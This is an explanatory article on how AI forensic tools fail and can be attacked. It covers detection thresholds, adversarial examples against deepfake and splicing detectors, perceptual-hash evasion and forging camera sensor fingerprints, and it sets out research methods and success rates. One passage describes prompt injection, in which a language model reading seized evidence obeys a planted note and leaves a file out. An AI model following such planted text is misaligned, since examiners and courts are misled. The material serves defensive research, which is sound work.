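# Misclassification and adversarial manipulation of AI-based forensic tools

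## What AI forensic tools do and how they can be made to fail

Digital forensics is the branch of forensic science that deals with recovering, analysing and reporting on data from electronic devices. Examiners now receive far more material than they can look through, so police forces and laboratories have turned to software that contains a trained model, which is a program that has learned from examples to do a task such as recognising weapons in pictures or measuring how alike two faces are. An AI forensic tool is any software of this kind whose output investigators use to find, classify, authenticate or attribute evidence. The UK government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists the triage of digital evidence, the summarising of case files, deepfake detection and facial recognition among the most promising uses. A related announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up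 investigations and fight crime*, promises large pilots of triage and summarising in up to ten forces over 2026-27, followed by extension to all forces.

These tools go wrong for two broad reasons. Someone may have manipulated the evidence, or the case material may differ from the material the developers used to train and test the tool.

### One phone, one photograph

Suppose police seize a phone that holds 50,000 images. One photograph shows the suspect in front of a warehouse, and the prosecution offers it as proof that he was there. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates several questions on which this claim rests: whether the image is authentic, who the person is, whether anyone altered part of the picture, and which device it came from. Different tools address these questions, but most work the same way. They turn the input into a numerical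 score and report a finding or a match when the score passes a cut-off, called the threshold.

Content sorting comes first, because examiners will not open 50,000 images one by one. The model scores each image for categories such as drugs, weapons or nudity, and tags the image if a score passes the threshold. In *Taking Magnet.AI Up a Notch in AXIOM 2.0*, Magnet Forensics describes an early version of its own sorter, in which the examiner chooses which models to run on which part of the evidence.

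If 200 of 50,000 images show weapons, and the sorter misses 5% of those and wrongly tags 1% of the rest, the examiner receives 190 real weapon pictures mixed with 498 others. The 498 are false positives, images wrongly reported as showing weapons. The ten weapon pictures left untagged are false negatives, which are harder to correct because nobody has a reason to open them. Real products make both kinds of mistake. In *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics*, Sanna, Regano and colleagues (2024) ran about 300 images through Magnet AI and Excire Photo AI, the sorters that two widely used forensic suites rely on. The tools left some sexual images out of the nudity category and put some deepfakes of actors in the same category as the real person. The test was preliminary and too small to give an error rate.

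Authenticity detectors take a single image and score how likely it is that a generative model made it. The score is often between 0 and 1, with a default threshold of 0.5 above which the tool reports "generated" rather than "real". *REALIS* (2026), a dataset study of such detectors, found that at this threshold they labelled 16% of real images "generated" on average, with individual detectors ranging from under 1% to 59%.

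How the threshold is set matters as much as which detector is used. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve detectors on real smartphone photographs. Eleven were published detectors, and the twelfth was the paper's own variant of one of them. Each detector's threshold was set where false alarms and missed fakes were equally common, first using older generated images and then recent ones. One detector, UnivFD, flagged 0.2% of the real photographs at the older threshold and 39.1% of the same photographs at the newer one. On the seized phone, that would mean 100 false alarms at the older threshold and about 19,500 at the newer one. However, UnivFD detects almost none of the recent fakes at the older threshold. The photographs came mostly from phones of the 2010s, and the detectors were research code. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a newer system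 that found 58% of fake images at a false-positive rate of 1%, so current products may do considerably better but still miss a large share of fakes.

Camera attribution asks whether this phone took the photograph. Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel of a sensor respond a little too strongly or too weakly to light, and the pattern, known as photo response non-uniformity or PRNU, recurs in every picture the sensor takes. In the procedure that *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) sets out, the examiner estimates the camera's pattern from 30 reference images, extracts the noise from the questioned photograph and measures how well the two agree. The score is the peak-to-correlation energy:

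PCE = (correlation with the two patterns aligned)² ÷ (average squared correlation with the patterns shifted out of alignment)

If the match score between a photograph's sensor noise pattern and a camera's exceeds 60, the tool reports that the camera took the photograph. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) recounts that researchers settled on 60 because false alarms at that level were negligible in earlier validation. The standard calculation is a fixed formula, though newer variants use neural networks to extract the noise pattern.

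That no longer holds for current phones. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 recent devices and found that image processing adds a component shared by phones of the same model, which raises the score between a photograph and the wrong phone. For the iPhone 17 Pro Max on one software version, a false-positive rate of 5% required a threshold of 1,527, which only 11.2% of true matches passed. When the researchers subtracted the average score of the other phones of that model, 93.8% passed. They do not consider the corrected score ready for casework, because no group contained more than six phones and the method assumes that the true phone is among the candidates.

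Face comparison software scores how closely the face from the photograph resembles each face in a database of known faces. It returns the best matches above the threshold, ranked by score, as a list of candidates that officers then check by eye.

In the last step, a language model summarises the chats, notes and file listings from the phone. It may write, for example, that the suspect visited the warehouse on a certain evening. The summary usually has no score or threshold, so its reader has no number to question. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles for such models: translating an examiner's requests into commands for other tools, triage and summary, interpreting content, and acting as an agent that plans and carries out an analysis with little oversight. The possible damage depends on the role's permissions. A model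 that can only read may draw a false conclusion, but one that can write files or reach the network may also change things on the examiner's computer.

### Moving the threshold

Face search provides the clearest figures on the effect of a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software used for face searches in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who had a picture among about 180,000 reference images and 3,914 searches for people who did not.

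| Threshold | False negatives: person is in the database, search misses them | False positives: person is not in the database, search returns someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.70, the search will almost certainly return the suspect if the database holds his picture, but a third of searches for people who are not in the database also return a candidate. At 0.90, searches for people who are not in the database return no candidates, but the algorithm misses about one in twelve of the people it should find. The test photographs were generally of good quality, so the algorithm would probably do worse with a dim or blurred image of a face outside a warehouse. These figures also apply only to this algorithm. UK Parliament POST, Parliament's science and technology office,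 gives 0.6 as the threshold in some live police systems. The lower threshold does not make those systems laxer, because different algorithms produce scores on different scales.

Setting the threshold means deciding which error to tolerate. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for database searches after learning that wrong matches disproportionately affected women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The share of searches that produced potential matches dropped from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. The two percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct.

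An evasion attack makes a tool miss something by pushing the score of a true item below the same threshold. A framing attack pushes the score of a false finding or link above it. Other things being equal, a laboratory that lowers its threshold to catch evasive suspects therefore makes framing easier.

### Where an error can enter

The warehouse photograph passes through several stages before it becomes evidence, and something can go wrong at each. At the first stage, the scene, someone may wear a mask of another person's face. This is a presentation attack, in which a person presents an artefact or an altered body feature to a biometric sensor to pass for someone else or avoid being recognised. Sunglasses and poor light can also spoil a comparison, even when nobody intends it.

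Once the file exists, whoever holds the phone can edit the picture, replace it, or rewrite the time and coordinates in its metadata. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a false coordinate is hard to notice because it looks plausible by itself, and the conflict with the scene becomes apparent only when someone compares the two. A person can also make the model misclassify the picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

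Once evidence reaches the laboratory, its data is copied, extracted and converted. Laboratories compute a hash, a digital checksum, of the original evidence and work on a copy. The hash reveals any later change to the data, but not whether someone doctored a picture before the seizure. Conversion can also lose content. In a test set-up that Breitinger and colleagues built, the link between the forensic program and the language model passed on every file as text, so the model never received any pictures, although it could read them.

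The model itself usually fails because of distribution shift, which means that the case material differs from the data used to build the tool. Training data can also be sabotaged, but a typical suspect lacks the access to do it. In the last stage, the examiner reads the output. People tend to check automated results less carefully than their own work, which psychologists call automation bias, so an attack only has to produce an output that the examiner would accept at a glance. Breitinger and colleagues include this in their threat model but have not measured it in examiners. Face searches have some protection because more than one officer typically reviews the candidates.

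### Who attacks, what they know and when they act

The obvious attacker is the suspect who wants material to stay hidden. He would use evasion, so that the tools don't tag the weapon pictures or match the face. A third party may instead want to frame the phone's owner, for example by planting the warehouse photograph with traces of the owner's camera in it.

A party may also want a court to distrust genuine evidence. *The End of Reality?* (Kellner, 2025) cites two American cases, *United States v. Reffitt* and *Huang v. Tesla*, in which defence counsel argued that recorded evidence could be a deepfake. A party can make this argument without tampering with the evidence. Given the false-positive rates of authenticity detectors, a party who tries enough of them on a real photograph has a fair chance of finding one that flags it as fake.

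Attackers differ in what they know. Some know only that an investigation might happen, some know the type of tool, and a few know the exact product, model and workflow. Machine learning research similarly distinguishes white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, which do not have access to its internals. Most suspects probably know little about the tools, but they may be able to learn more about those that use language models. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a commercial product ships with the same prompts and workflows for every customer, so anyone who obtains a copy can study it at leisure. The attacker still has to guess the right product and version.

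Most opportunities for manipulation come before the seizure, when the suspect controls everything on the phone and needs no access to the investigation. Anything he plants or alters takes effect only when a tool processes it, perhaps months later. He can also set a trigger in advance, such as one that erases the phone after repeated failed attempts to unlock it. An attacker who contaminates data that a laboratory reuses across cases could affect investigations unrelated to him. A party who disputes genuine evidence can wait until the trial to do so.

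### An older practice with new targets

Anti-forensics is any attempt to make evidence unavailable, misleading or less useful to an investigation. Investigators encountered most of these aims long before they had AI tools. *SoK*, a systematic review of the field (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026), traces the definitions back to 2005, when Peron and Legary wrote of limiting what investigators could identify, collect and validate. In 2006, Liu and Brown named the data, the tools and the analyst as targets, and Harris sorted the methods into destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its sources and counterfeiting it. Later classifications have built on this early work.

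The review distinguishes anti-forensics from ordinary difficulties by intent. A cloud provider that deletes old files to save money creates a problem for investigators, but a hacker who deletes log files to cover his tracks is engaging in anti-forensics. So is someone who installs deniable encryption to conceal evidence, whereas encryption that a phone applies by default is an ordinary difficulty. The processing that weakens the camera pattern in a new iPhone is also an ordinary difficulty, but it is an attack if a suspect strips the pattern out on purpose. The attribution score may be equally low in both cases, so an examiner who has only the score cannot tell them apart. A suspect may also exploit an existing weakness, for instance by choosing a phone model on which attribution is known to work badly.

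Schneider and colleagues ended their search in July 2024 and narrowed its 12,853 results to 123 papers. Of these, 42 dealt with falsifying or manipulating data, 29 with hiding it and 25 with attacking forensic tools or methods. Only three dealt with adversarial examples, and the review found no anti-forensic work on the use of AI for digital forensics. Part of this gap comes from the selection criteria, which admitted only papers with an explicit anti-forensic purpose and so excluded most deepfake research. Computer scientists had studied how to fool classifiers for years, but few of them were considering forensic uses.

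Breitinger and colleagues have since applied the older scheme to attacks on language models, and most of the attacks fit. Attackers used to hide evidence by encrypting or concealing it, but they can hide an incriminating message from a model that reads only text by saving the message as an image. They used to crash tools by overloading them, and can now supply more material than a model can process at once, so that it misses part of the evidence. A forged chat log misleads a model much as it misleads a person. Breitinger and colleagues regard only prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the evidence as an instruction, as new with generative models. For example, a language model may treat a note that a file is irrelevant as an instruction to leave the file out, whereas a human examiner can check the claim.

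## Small deliberate changes to images, recordings and files

Adversarial examples are inputs with deliberate changes that can be too slight to see. They affect almost every kind of trained classifier, including the content sorters and authenticity detectors that would process the warehouse photograph. They are an older problem than prompt injection, which only works on models that read text.

### Why a tiny change can reverse a result

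A classifier adds up a large number of weak clues. In the simplest, linear case, it multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and sums the results. Suppose there are 1,000 features and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker can lower the score by subtracting 0.1 from each feature with a positive weight and adding 0.1 to each feature with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so together they lower it by 1.0. An item that scored 0.9 now scores −0.1, well below a threshold of 0.5, even though each feature changed by only 0.1.

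Random changes of the same size have much less effect, because about half of them raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net change of √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. A tool can therefore do well in tests with noisy pictures and still fail against someone who knows whether to raise or lower each value. The attacker's advantage over random changes grows with the square root of the number of features, from a factor of about 32 for 1,000 features to nearly 390 for the roughly 150,000 colour values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

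Neural networks are not linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of a given picture they often behave almost as if they were. The attacker then needs the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the score's response to a small change in each pixel. The general form of the problem is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the picture, δ the change, f the model and y the true label. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets further from the true label, and ε is the most that any single colour value may change. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels for each colour, so a bound of 8/255 means no value changes by more than eight levels. Raising the loss lowers the "generated" score of a generated image (evasion) and raises that of a real photograph (framing).

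An attacker can alter the amplitude values in a sound recording much as they would the pixels in an image. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, note that similar attacks have worked against classifiers for audio, video and text. Some files, such as programs, are harder to alter than images. Changing an arbitrary byte may stop a program from running, so the attacker has fewer places to make changes. Most of the forensic measurements concern still images, and Barni, Stamm and Tondi (2018), in *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, described image research as more advanced than work on video and audio.

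### How much the attacker has to know

Computing the gradient directly requires full access to the model, so it is a white-box attack. Attackers without that access may still be able to submit pictures to the tool and see the scores. They can then make small changes to a picture and use the scores to estimate how to alter it further. This query-based attack may take thousands of submissions, and usually more if the tool returns only a verdict. Attackers can also train or download a similar model, compute the changes on that, and hope that the altered picture also fools the target. Researchers call it transfer when an adversarial example succeeds against a model other than the one it was made for.

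A cruder method, which needs no model, is to put the file through ordinary processing, such as recompression, resizing or filtering, in the hope of removing whatever the detector responds to. Barni, Stamm and Tondi call this laundering. According to Carlini and Farid, it alone often lowers the share of fakes that a detector catches by more than ten percentage points. They also point out that a forger who needs any convincing portrait, rather than a particular one, can keep trying. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, one in ten gets through on average.

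A suspect is in a weaker position than these forgers because he cannot submit pictures to a police laboratory's software and never sees its scores. He could practise on a commercial detection service before the seizure, but he would not know whether the police use the same one. White-box access is realistic only if the tool, or a large part of it, is a published model.

### Faint traces

Authenticity detectors often rely on much fainter signals than the shapes that distinguish a dog from a cat. Image generators and editing programs leave slight statistical regularities in the pixel values, and an equally slight change can hide them. Barni, Stamm and Tondi attribute much of the success of anti-forensic methods to the weakness of these traces, and add that most developers of forensic tools had not accounted for an adversary.

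Carlini and Farid found that fooling a fake-image detector took changes roughly ten times smaller than fooling an object classifier working on pictures of the same size. When they averaged the changes over 2,000 images, they saw a regular grid aligned with the 8-by-8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected but had not confirmed that the detector's training images contained a compression artefact. If so, the detector had partly learned a feature unrelated to whether a picture is fake.

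Changes this faint are also easy to destroy. Image files normally store colour values as whole numbers, so the smallest changes that Carlini and Farid computed were lost to rounding when they saved the picture. Changes of one whole brightness level survived, in some cases even after JPEG compression. Messaging apps and social networks often shrink and recompress pictures, which may undo an attack. A forensic copy of a seized phone, however, matches the original bit for bit, so a change that the suspect saved on the phone reaches the laboratory intact. Only the tool's own resizing or conversion can then disturb it.

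Early work on transfer, where an attack made for one network also fools another, was fairly reassuring for examiners. Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, tested attacks on networks that detect edits to a picture, such as smoothing or resizing. The attacks nearly always fooled the original network but mostly failed on networks with a different architecture, different training photographs or both. In one exception, an attack on a smoothing detector carried over to a different architecture in 82.5% of cases. Researchers had found transfer to be much more common in object recognition.

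These attacks transferred poorly partly because they stopped as soon as the score crossed the threshold. A second network with a slightly different decision boundary will then still give the right answer. Attacks that push the score further past the threshold transfer better, but the change is somewhat more visible. The early results were therefore a poor guide to what a more determined attacker could do.

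### Detectors of generated images

Carlini and Farid mainly attacked a detector that recognised images from generators not in its training data and coped well with blurring and recompression. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the detector ranks almost every fake as more real than the real images.

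The detector had an AUC of about 0.97 before the attacks. With full access to it, the researchers made it accept half of the fakes as real by changing 1% of the pixels by one brightness level, and nearly all of them by changing less than 11%. Making it label half of the real images as fake took a larger change, just under 7% of the pixels. A single patch of noise, identical for every image and covering 1% of its area, reduced the AUC to 0.085, though anyone looking at the picture would notice the patch.

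For the transfer attack, Carlini and Farid trained a cruder detector, with an AUC of 0.85, and made images that fooled it. On these images, the original target's AUC dropped to 0.22. They did not use the target's internals, but they trained their substitute on images from the same generator the target's developers had used, an advantage most suspects would not have. The detectors and generators in this study are now outdated.

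In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer detectors and released 216,000 altered images as a public dataset, which developers can use to check their own tools. The originals were 4,800 real images and 19,200 images from four generators. With full access to the detectors and changes limited to 16 brightness levels, the attack reduced the AUC of all seven detectors to 0.05 or less. Random noise within the same limits lowered the AUC by 10% to 16%, whereas computed changes lowered it by 65% to 87%, even though these were transfer attacks, computed using different detectors from the ones tested.

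Attacks computed on a single detector transferred mainly to closely related ones. Several of the seven detectors were built on CLIP, a publicly available model trained to match pictures with captions. Changes computed on one CLIP-based detector also defeated the others but barely affected two conventional detectors. When the researchers attacked six detectors at once and tested the seventh, being unrelated gave little protection, and the AUC of the seventh fell to between 0.02 and 0.36.

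The attacker still had an advantage in that test, because Eddoubi and colleagues had retrained four of the seven detectors on the same collection of images. Five independently trained detectors resisted the attack better overall. At the 16-level limit, three of them lost 20% to 25% of their AUC, while the AUC of the other two fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34. A suspect who knows nothing about the laboratory's detector might therefore have a modest or a very large effect on its performance, and could not predict which.

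These figures probably overstate the danger in one respect, because the researchers altered the real images as well as the fakes, pushing the two groups in opposite directions. The genuine photographs on a phone would usually be unaltered, so a detector would separate them from the fakes better than it did in these tests. The larger changes also distort the images measurably, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not describe them as imperceptible. JPEG compression at a common quality setting made the attack much weaker against the CLIP-based detectors but had less effect with most of the others.

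Small deliberate changes can also fool commercial detectors. In a small test by Eddoubi and colleagues with 50 generated images, Sightengine recognised 66% of the unaltered images and none of the altered versions, while the detection rate of Hive's tool fell from 60% to 44%. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) also successfully attacked a commercial tool in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*.

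### When many detectors share one foundation model

CLIP is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. Instead of training a detector from scratch, they can train a small classifier on CLIP's numerical descriptions of pictures. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* found in 2023 that such detectors work well on images from unfamiliar generators and are largely independent of low-level forensic traces. This may explain why attacks on conventional detectors transfer to them so poorly. However, many detectors now use CLIP, and anyone can download it.

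Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) took advantage of this in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*. They computed their changes using only the public CLIP model, without using the detectors they were attacking. CLIP represents pictures and text in the same numerical space, so the researchers could describe the qualities of authentic and forged pictures in words, then shift a forged picture's representation away from the descriptions of forged pictures and towards those of authentic ones. They tested the altered pictures on six recent detectors, limiting the changes to eight brightness levels.

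| Detector and type of fake | Fakes recognised before the attack | Fakes recognised after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SIDA, fully generated | 99.5% | 26.5% |
| SIDA, locally edited | 93.7% | 10.0% |
| AIDE, fully generated | 96.5% | 14.2% |
| FakeVLM, generated and manipulated | 99.3% | 37.6% |
| LEGION, fully generated | 74.7% | 0.5% |
| Effort, manipulated faces | 90.8% | 9.4% |
| Forensics Adapter, manipulated faces | 62.5% | 5.6% |

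Real images given the same treatment still passed as real more than 95% of the time, and for Effort the share rose from 67.2% to 95.5%. Because the attack pushes every picture towards "real", it helps fakes evade detection but would not help with framing. Li and colleagues tested compression on four detectors and found that it did little to stop the attack. As in the linear example, the direction of the change mattered more than its size. Disrupting CLIP's representation in no particular direction left Effort's recognition of fakes almost unchanged, at 91.4%.

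AIDE and Effort were also in the RAID tests, where changes up to twice as large lowered their AUC by only about a fifth. The two results are not directly comparable because the test images and the metrics differed. A shift that moves all scores by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged but can sharply reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold. Even so, part of the gap probably arises because the more damaging attack targeted a component that the detectors contain rather than a set of similar detectors.

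The attack requires much less knowledge than a white-box attack on the whole detector. The attacker has to know or guess that the tool uses CLIP, and know whether the picture is fully generated or only partly edited, which a forger already knows. A suspect may not be able to find out what a commercial product contains, but CLIP is common enough to be a reasonable guess. Few suspects could write the attack software themselves, but using someone else's takes far less skill. Mavali and colleagues found that replacing CLIP with a version more resistant to attack helps only partially.

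### Written explanations that support the wrong verdict

Some newer detectors are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input and produce a text answer. They give a verdict, reasons for it and sometimes a map of the edited area. The reasons should help an examiner catch mistakes, such as when the model classifies a picture as real but its reasons include odd edges around a face.

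The attack by Li and colleagues removed this warning sign in the examples they examined. Before the attack, SIDA correctly classified a picture of a clock as fake, and its explanation referred to "physically incorrect reflections". After the attack, it classified the same picture as real, and its explanation referred to "physically accurate light interactions".

In *JECA²*, Qian (2026) tried to make SIDA give wrong verdicts with explanations that supported them, and measured how well this worked. The main test used 3,000 locally edited pictures and counted only those that SIDA had classified as fake before the attack. Altering just the picture made SIDA classify 80.3% of these as real. When Qian also altered the prompt, in the numerical form in which the model processes it, the figure rose to 87.2%. GPT-4 then rated how well the explanations supported the wrong verdicts, on a scale from 1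 to 5. The combined attack averaged 4.15, while two standard attacks that altered only the picture scored 2.05 and 2.31 because the explanations still tended to mention signs of editing. Human examiners might notice contradictions that GPT-4 missed.

Both success rates are for attacks with full access to SIDA and an exact map of the edited region. A forger can supply the map because he knows what he edited, and the attack still reached 78.6% with an automatically estimated map. But Qian associates access to the prompt with an insider or a compromised installation. A suspect cannot get that access by preparing files on his phone.

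The attack was much less effective without access to the target model. Pictures made to fool SIDA fooled another forensic model, FakeShield, in 38.5% of cases. Against three general-purpose commercial models (GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro), the success rate was between 11.9% and 18.2%, compared with 2.7% for random noise. These three models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. The transfer results are still more relevant than the 87.2% to a typical suspect, who would not have access to the target model.

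### Making an innocent region look forged

The attacks so far mostly hide a forgery. In *Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics*, Boato, De Natale and colleagues (2024) hid a forgery and made another region of the same picture falsely appear forged. Splicing means pasting part of one picture into another. A splicing detector computes noise or camera characteristics for each small region and marks regions that do not fit the rest on a heat map. The mimicry attack adjusts the pixels so that the spliced region's characteristics resemble its surroundings and a region chosen by the attacker stands out.

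If someone has pasted the suspect into the warehouse photograph, such an attack might make the heat map show nothing unusual about him and instead highlight a van that was really there. An examiner could then conclude that the van, rather than the suspect, had been added to the photograph.

Boato and colleagues tested the attack on two published detectors, Noiseprint and EXIF-SC, with 280 spliced pictures from two collections. On one collection, EXIF-SC's typical heat-map value, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.74 to 0.05 in the spliced area and rose from 0.10 to 0.82 in the decoy area. Lowering the threshold did not solve the problem. At the setting most favourable to the examiner, the detectors still marked at least 85% of the spliced area, but also more than half of the untouched background.

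The attacker in this study knew the part of the detector that computes the regional characteristics, but not the later steps that turn them into a heat map. Such knowledge is plausible for tools based on published research and less so for a proprietary product. Pictures altered to deceive Noiseprint barely affected EXIF-SC's ability to locate the real splice, and those altered to deceive EXIF-SC only partly impaired Noiseprint. A laboratory that compares two unrelated detectors would therefore have a good chance of noticing a disagreement, especially if the attacker does not expect the second detector. But when Boato and colleagues applied the attacks for both detectors one after the other, the decoy showed up in both heat maps.

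### Perceptual hashing and near-matches

Investigators also search seized devices for copies of known pictures, such as images of child abuse. An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, so investigators use perceptual hashes, which give similar images similar short codes, to find altered ones. One common method, pHash, reduces a picture to its coarse pattern of light and dark and records this in 64 bits. The software then counts the positions at which two codes differ (the Hamming distance) and reports a match if the count is at or below a threshold. A lower count means a stronger match, unlike with most of the scores discussed so far.

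The threshold has to allow some difference, or the method would be no better than an ordinary hash. As a result, a copy of a known picture can differ too much from the original to match, and an unrelated picture can match by accident. Suppose the software accepts up to 10 differing bits out of 64. If the codes of unrelated pictures were random, two of them would match about once in 100 million comparisons. Checking the 50,000 images on the seized phone against a list of one million known images takes 50 billion comparisons, which would produce about 500 false matches.

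Many real pictures share the same coarse layout. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, shows unrelated pictures whose codes differ by a single bit. One group includes a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a uniform background. The same hash was also sensitive to mirroring, cropping and colour shifts. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of image-matching methods, found that 64-bit codes produced more than one false match per 100 million comparisons even when a match required identical codes.

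Missed matches are common too, at least in some material, so a list of matches can be almost free of errors and still be incomplete. For *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of duplicates in medical image datasets, researchers checked 5,000 pairs by hand. Of the pairs the hash had flagged, 99% were true duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the sampled pairs it had not flagged. Those unflagged pairs were each image's closest candidates, so the proportion among all unflagged pairs would be far lower. Medical scans also differ from the pictures on a phone, so the results may not apply to those.

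Studies conflict on how well perceptual hashing withstands deliberate evasion. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) got more than 99.9% of images past perceptual hashing in a black-box setting while preserving their content. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found three widely used algorithms, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, notably robust against black-box evasion. The results depend heavily on the algorithm, the threshold and how much visible change counts as acceptable, so neither study establishes how a particular police tool would perform.

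Detection software is clearly easier to evade for someone who has access to it. NeuralHash is a neural network that Apple developed to check pictures on users' devices. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found that someone with access to the model could evade it with only minor changes to a picture, and argued that this would probably remain true of any system that runs on the user's device. A suspect cannot access a laboratory's matching software, but may know or guess which standard algorithm it uses.

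Attackers can also try to cause a false match. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), someone could alter a prohibited picture before it enters the reference database so that its code matches that of a harmless one. Anyone who has the harmless picture would then trigger a match. The attacker would need influence over what goes into the database, which an ordinary suspect does not have. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* similarly warns that a government or organisation that controls the scanning system could spread manipulated images and flag the people who download them.

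A tool's resistance to evasion means little without its rate of false matches, because a tool that matches everything cannot be evaded but its matches are worthless as evidence. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tested a way of hardening several perceptual hashes and found that, for most of them, false matches between unrelated images stayed near zero or unchanged. One hash, C-PDQ, had a collision (false match) rate of 100% in the tested configuration, even before the hardening. When a tool otherwise works, an examiner can usually recognise a false match by opening the file and comparing it with the known picture.

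## Forging the traces that link a photograph to a camera

A hash match links a photograph to a picture already on a list. In the warehouse case, investigators also want to link the photograph to the seized phone, using the noise from the phone's sensor. Someone can create a false match by copying this noise into a picture the phone never took, and the image processing in recent phones can create one by accident.

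### How sensor noise identifies a camera

The error that a flawed pixel makes grows with brightness. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive records 101 where it should record 100, and 202 where it should record 200. The standard model of a photograph is therefore:

Y = (1 + K) × X + Θ

Here Y is the recorded image, X is the light that reached the sensor, and Θ is all other noise. K is the sensor's PRNU pattern, with one small positive or negative value for each pixel. All multiplications and divisions apply pixel by pixel.

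The examiner does not know X, but can approximate it with a denoising filter F, which smooths the picture. Subtracting the smoothed picture from the original leaves the noise residual W:

W = Y − F(Y)

The residual contains the sensor's pattern, random noise and some remnants of the scene that the filter mistook for noise. To isolate the pattern, the examiner combines the residuals of many photographs from the same camera:

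K̂ = Σ(Wᵢ × Yᵢ) ÷ Σ(Yᵢ²)

The sums run over the photographs, numbered i, and the result K̂ is called the camera's fingerprint. It is a weighted average in which bright areas count for more, because the pattern is stronger there. The random noise and scene remnants differ between photographs and mostly cancel out, while the pattern stays the same. Evenly lit photographs, such as those of a clear sky, work best because they leave few remnants. The examiner also filters out regularities from colour processing and compression.

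The last step compares the questioned photograph's residual with K̂ × Y, the noise that this camera should have added to this scene. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) measures how well the two agree. It is a ratio of squared correlations, so a score of 60, the usual threshold, means that the correlation is about 7.7 times as large when the two are aligned as it typically is when they are not. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) tested the method on over a million images from 6,896 cameras, which predate the processing in today's phones. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) reports that a threshold of 60 in that test gave one false alarm in 100,000 comparisons and detected 97.6% of true matches.

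### Copying a fingerprint from someone's photographs

A high score points to a particular camera only if that camera's fingerprint cannot get into a picture any other way. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen's *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* describes how an attacker could frame a camera's owner by estimating the fingerprint from a set of the camera's images and adding it to a picture from a different camera.

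An attacker can estimate a camera's fingerprint the same way an examiner does, by averaging the residuals of enough photographs from that camera. The owner may have posted plenty of them. The attacker then adds a faint copy of the fingerprint to an unrelated picture, making the copy stronger in bright areas, as a real sensor would. The examiner's software finds the expected pattern and reports a match. A suspect can also do the reverse, weakening the pattern in his own pictures to keep them from being traced to his camera.

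An attacker can easily find suitable photographs taken by some people. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, estimated fingerprints for 486 phones and cameras from pictures on Flickr, a photo-sharing site where many users allow downloads of the original files. They were testing the identification method, but an attacker would need the same material. Pictures from sites that shrink and recompress them probably give poorer estimates.

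In *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, Geradts (2026) measured the attack at the Netherlands Forensic Institute and released the software so that laboratories can test their own procedures. In each of 100 simulated cases, the attacker estimated a camera's fingerprint from ten of its pictures and added it to a picture from another camera. The score for a match with the copied camera rose from about 0 to 60. Geradts had set the strength of the copy to reach exactly that score, so the size of the change to the picture is more informative. It was typically equivalent to about 0.3 of one brightness level on the usual scale of 256, far too small to see. The simulated sensors were only 128 by 128 pixels, and the test left out the compression and colour processing that complicate real photographs.

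### The triangle test

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen also found a way to detect such forgeries. The attacker's fingerprint always contains faint remnants of the scenes in the photographs used to make it, and these carry over when the attacker adds it to another picture. The forgery therefore has slightly more in common with each stolen photograph than two genuine pictures from the same camera have with each other.

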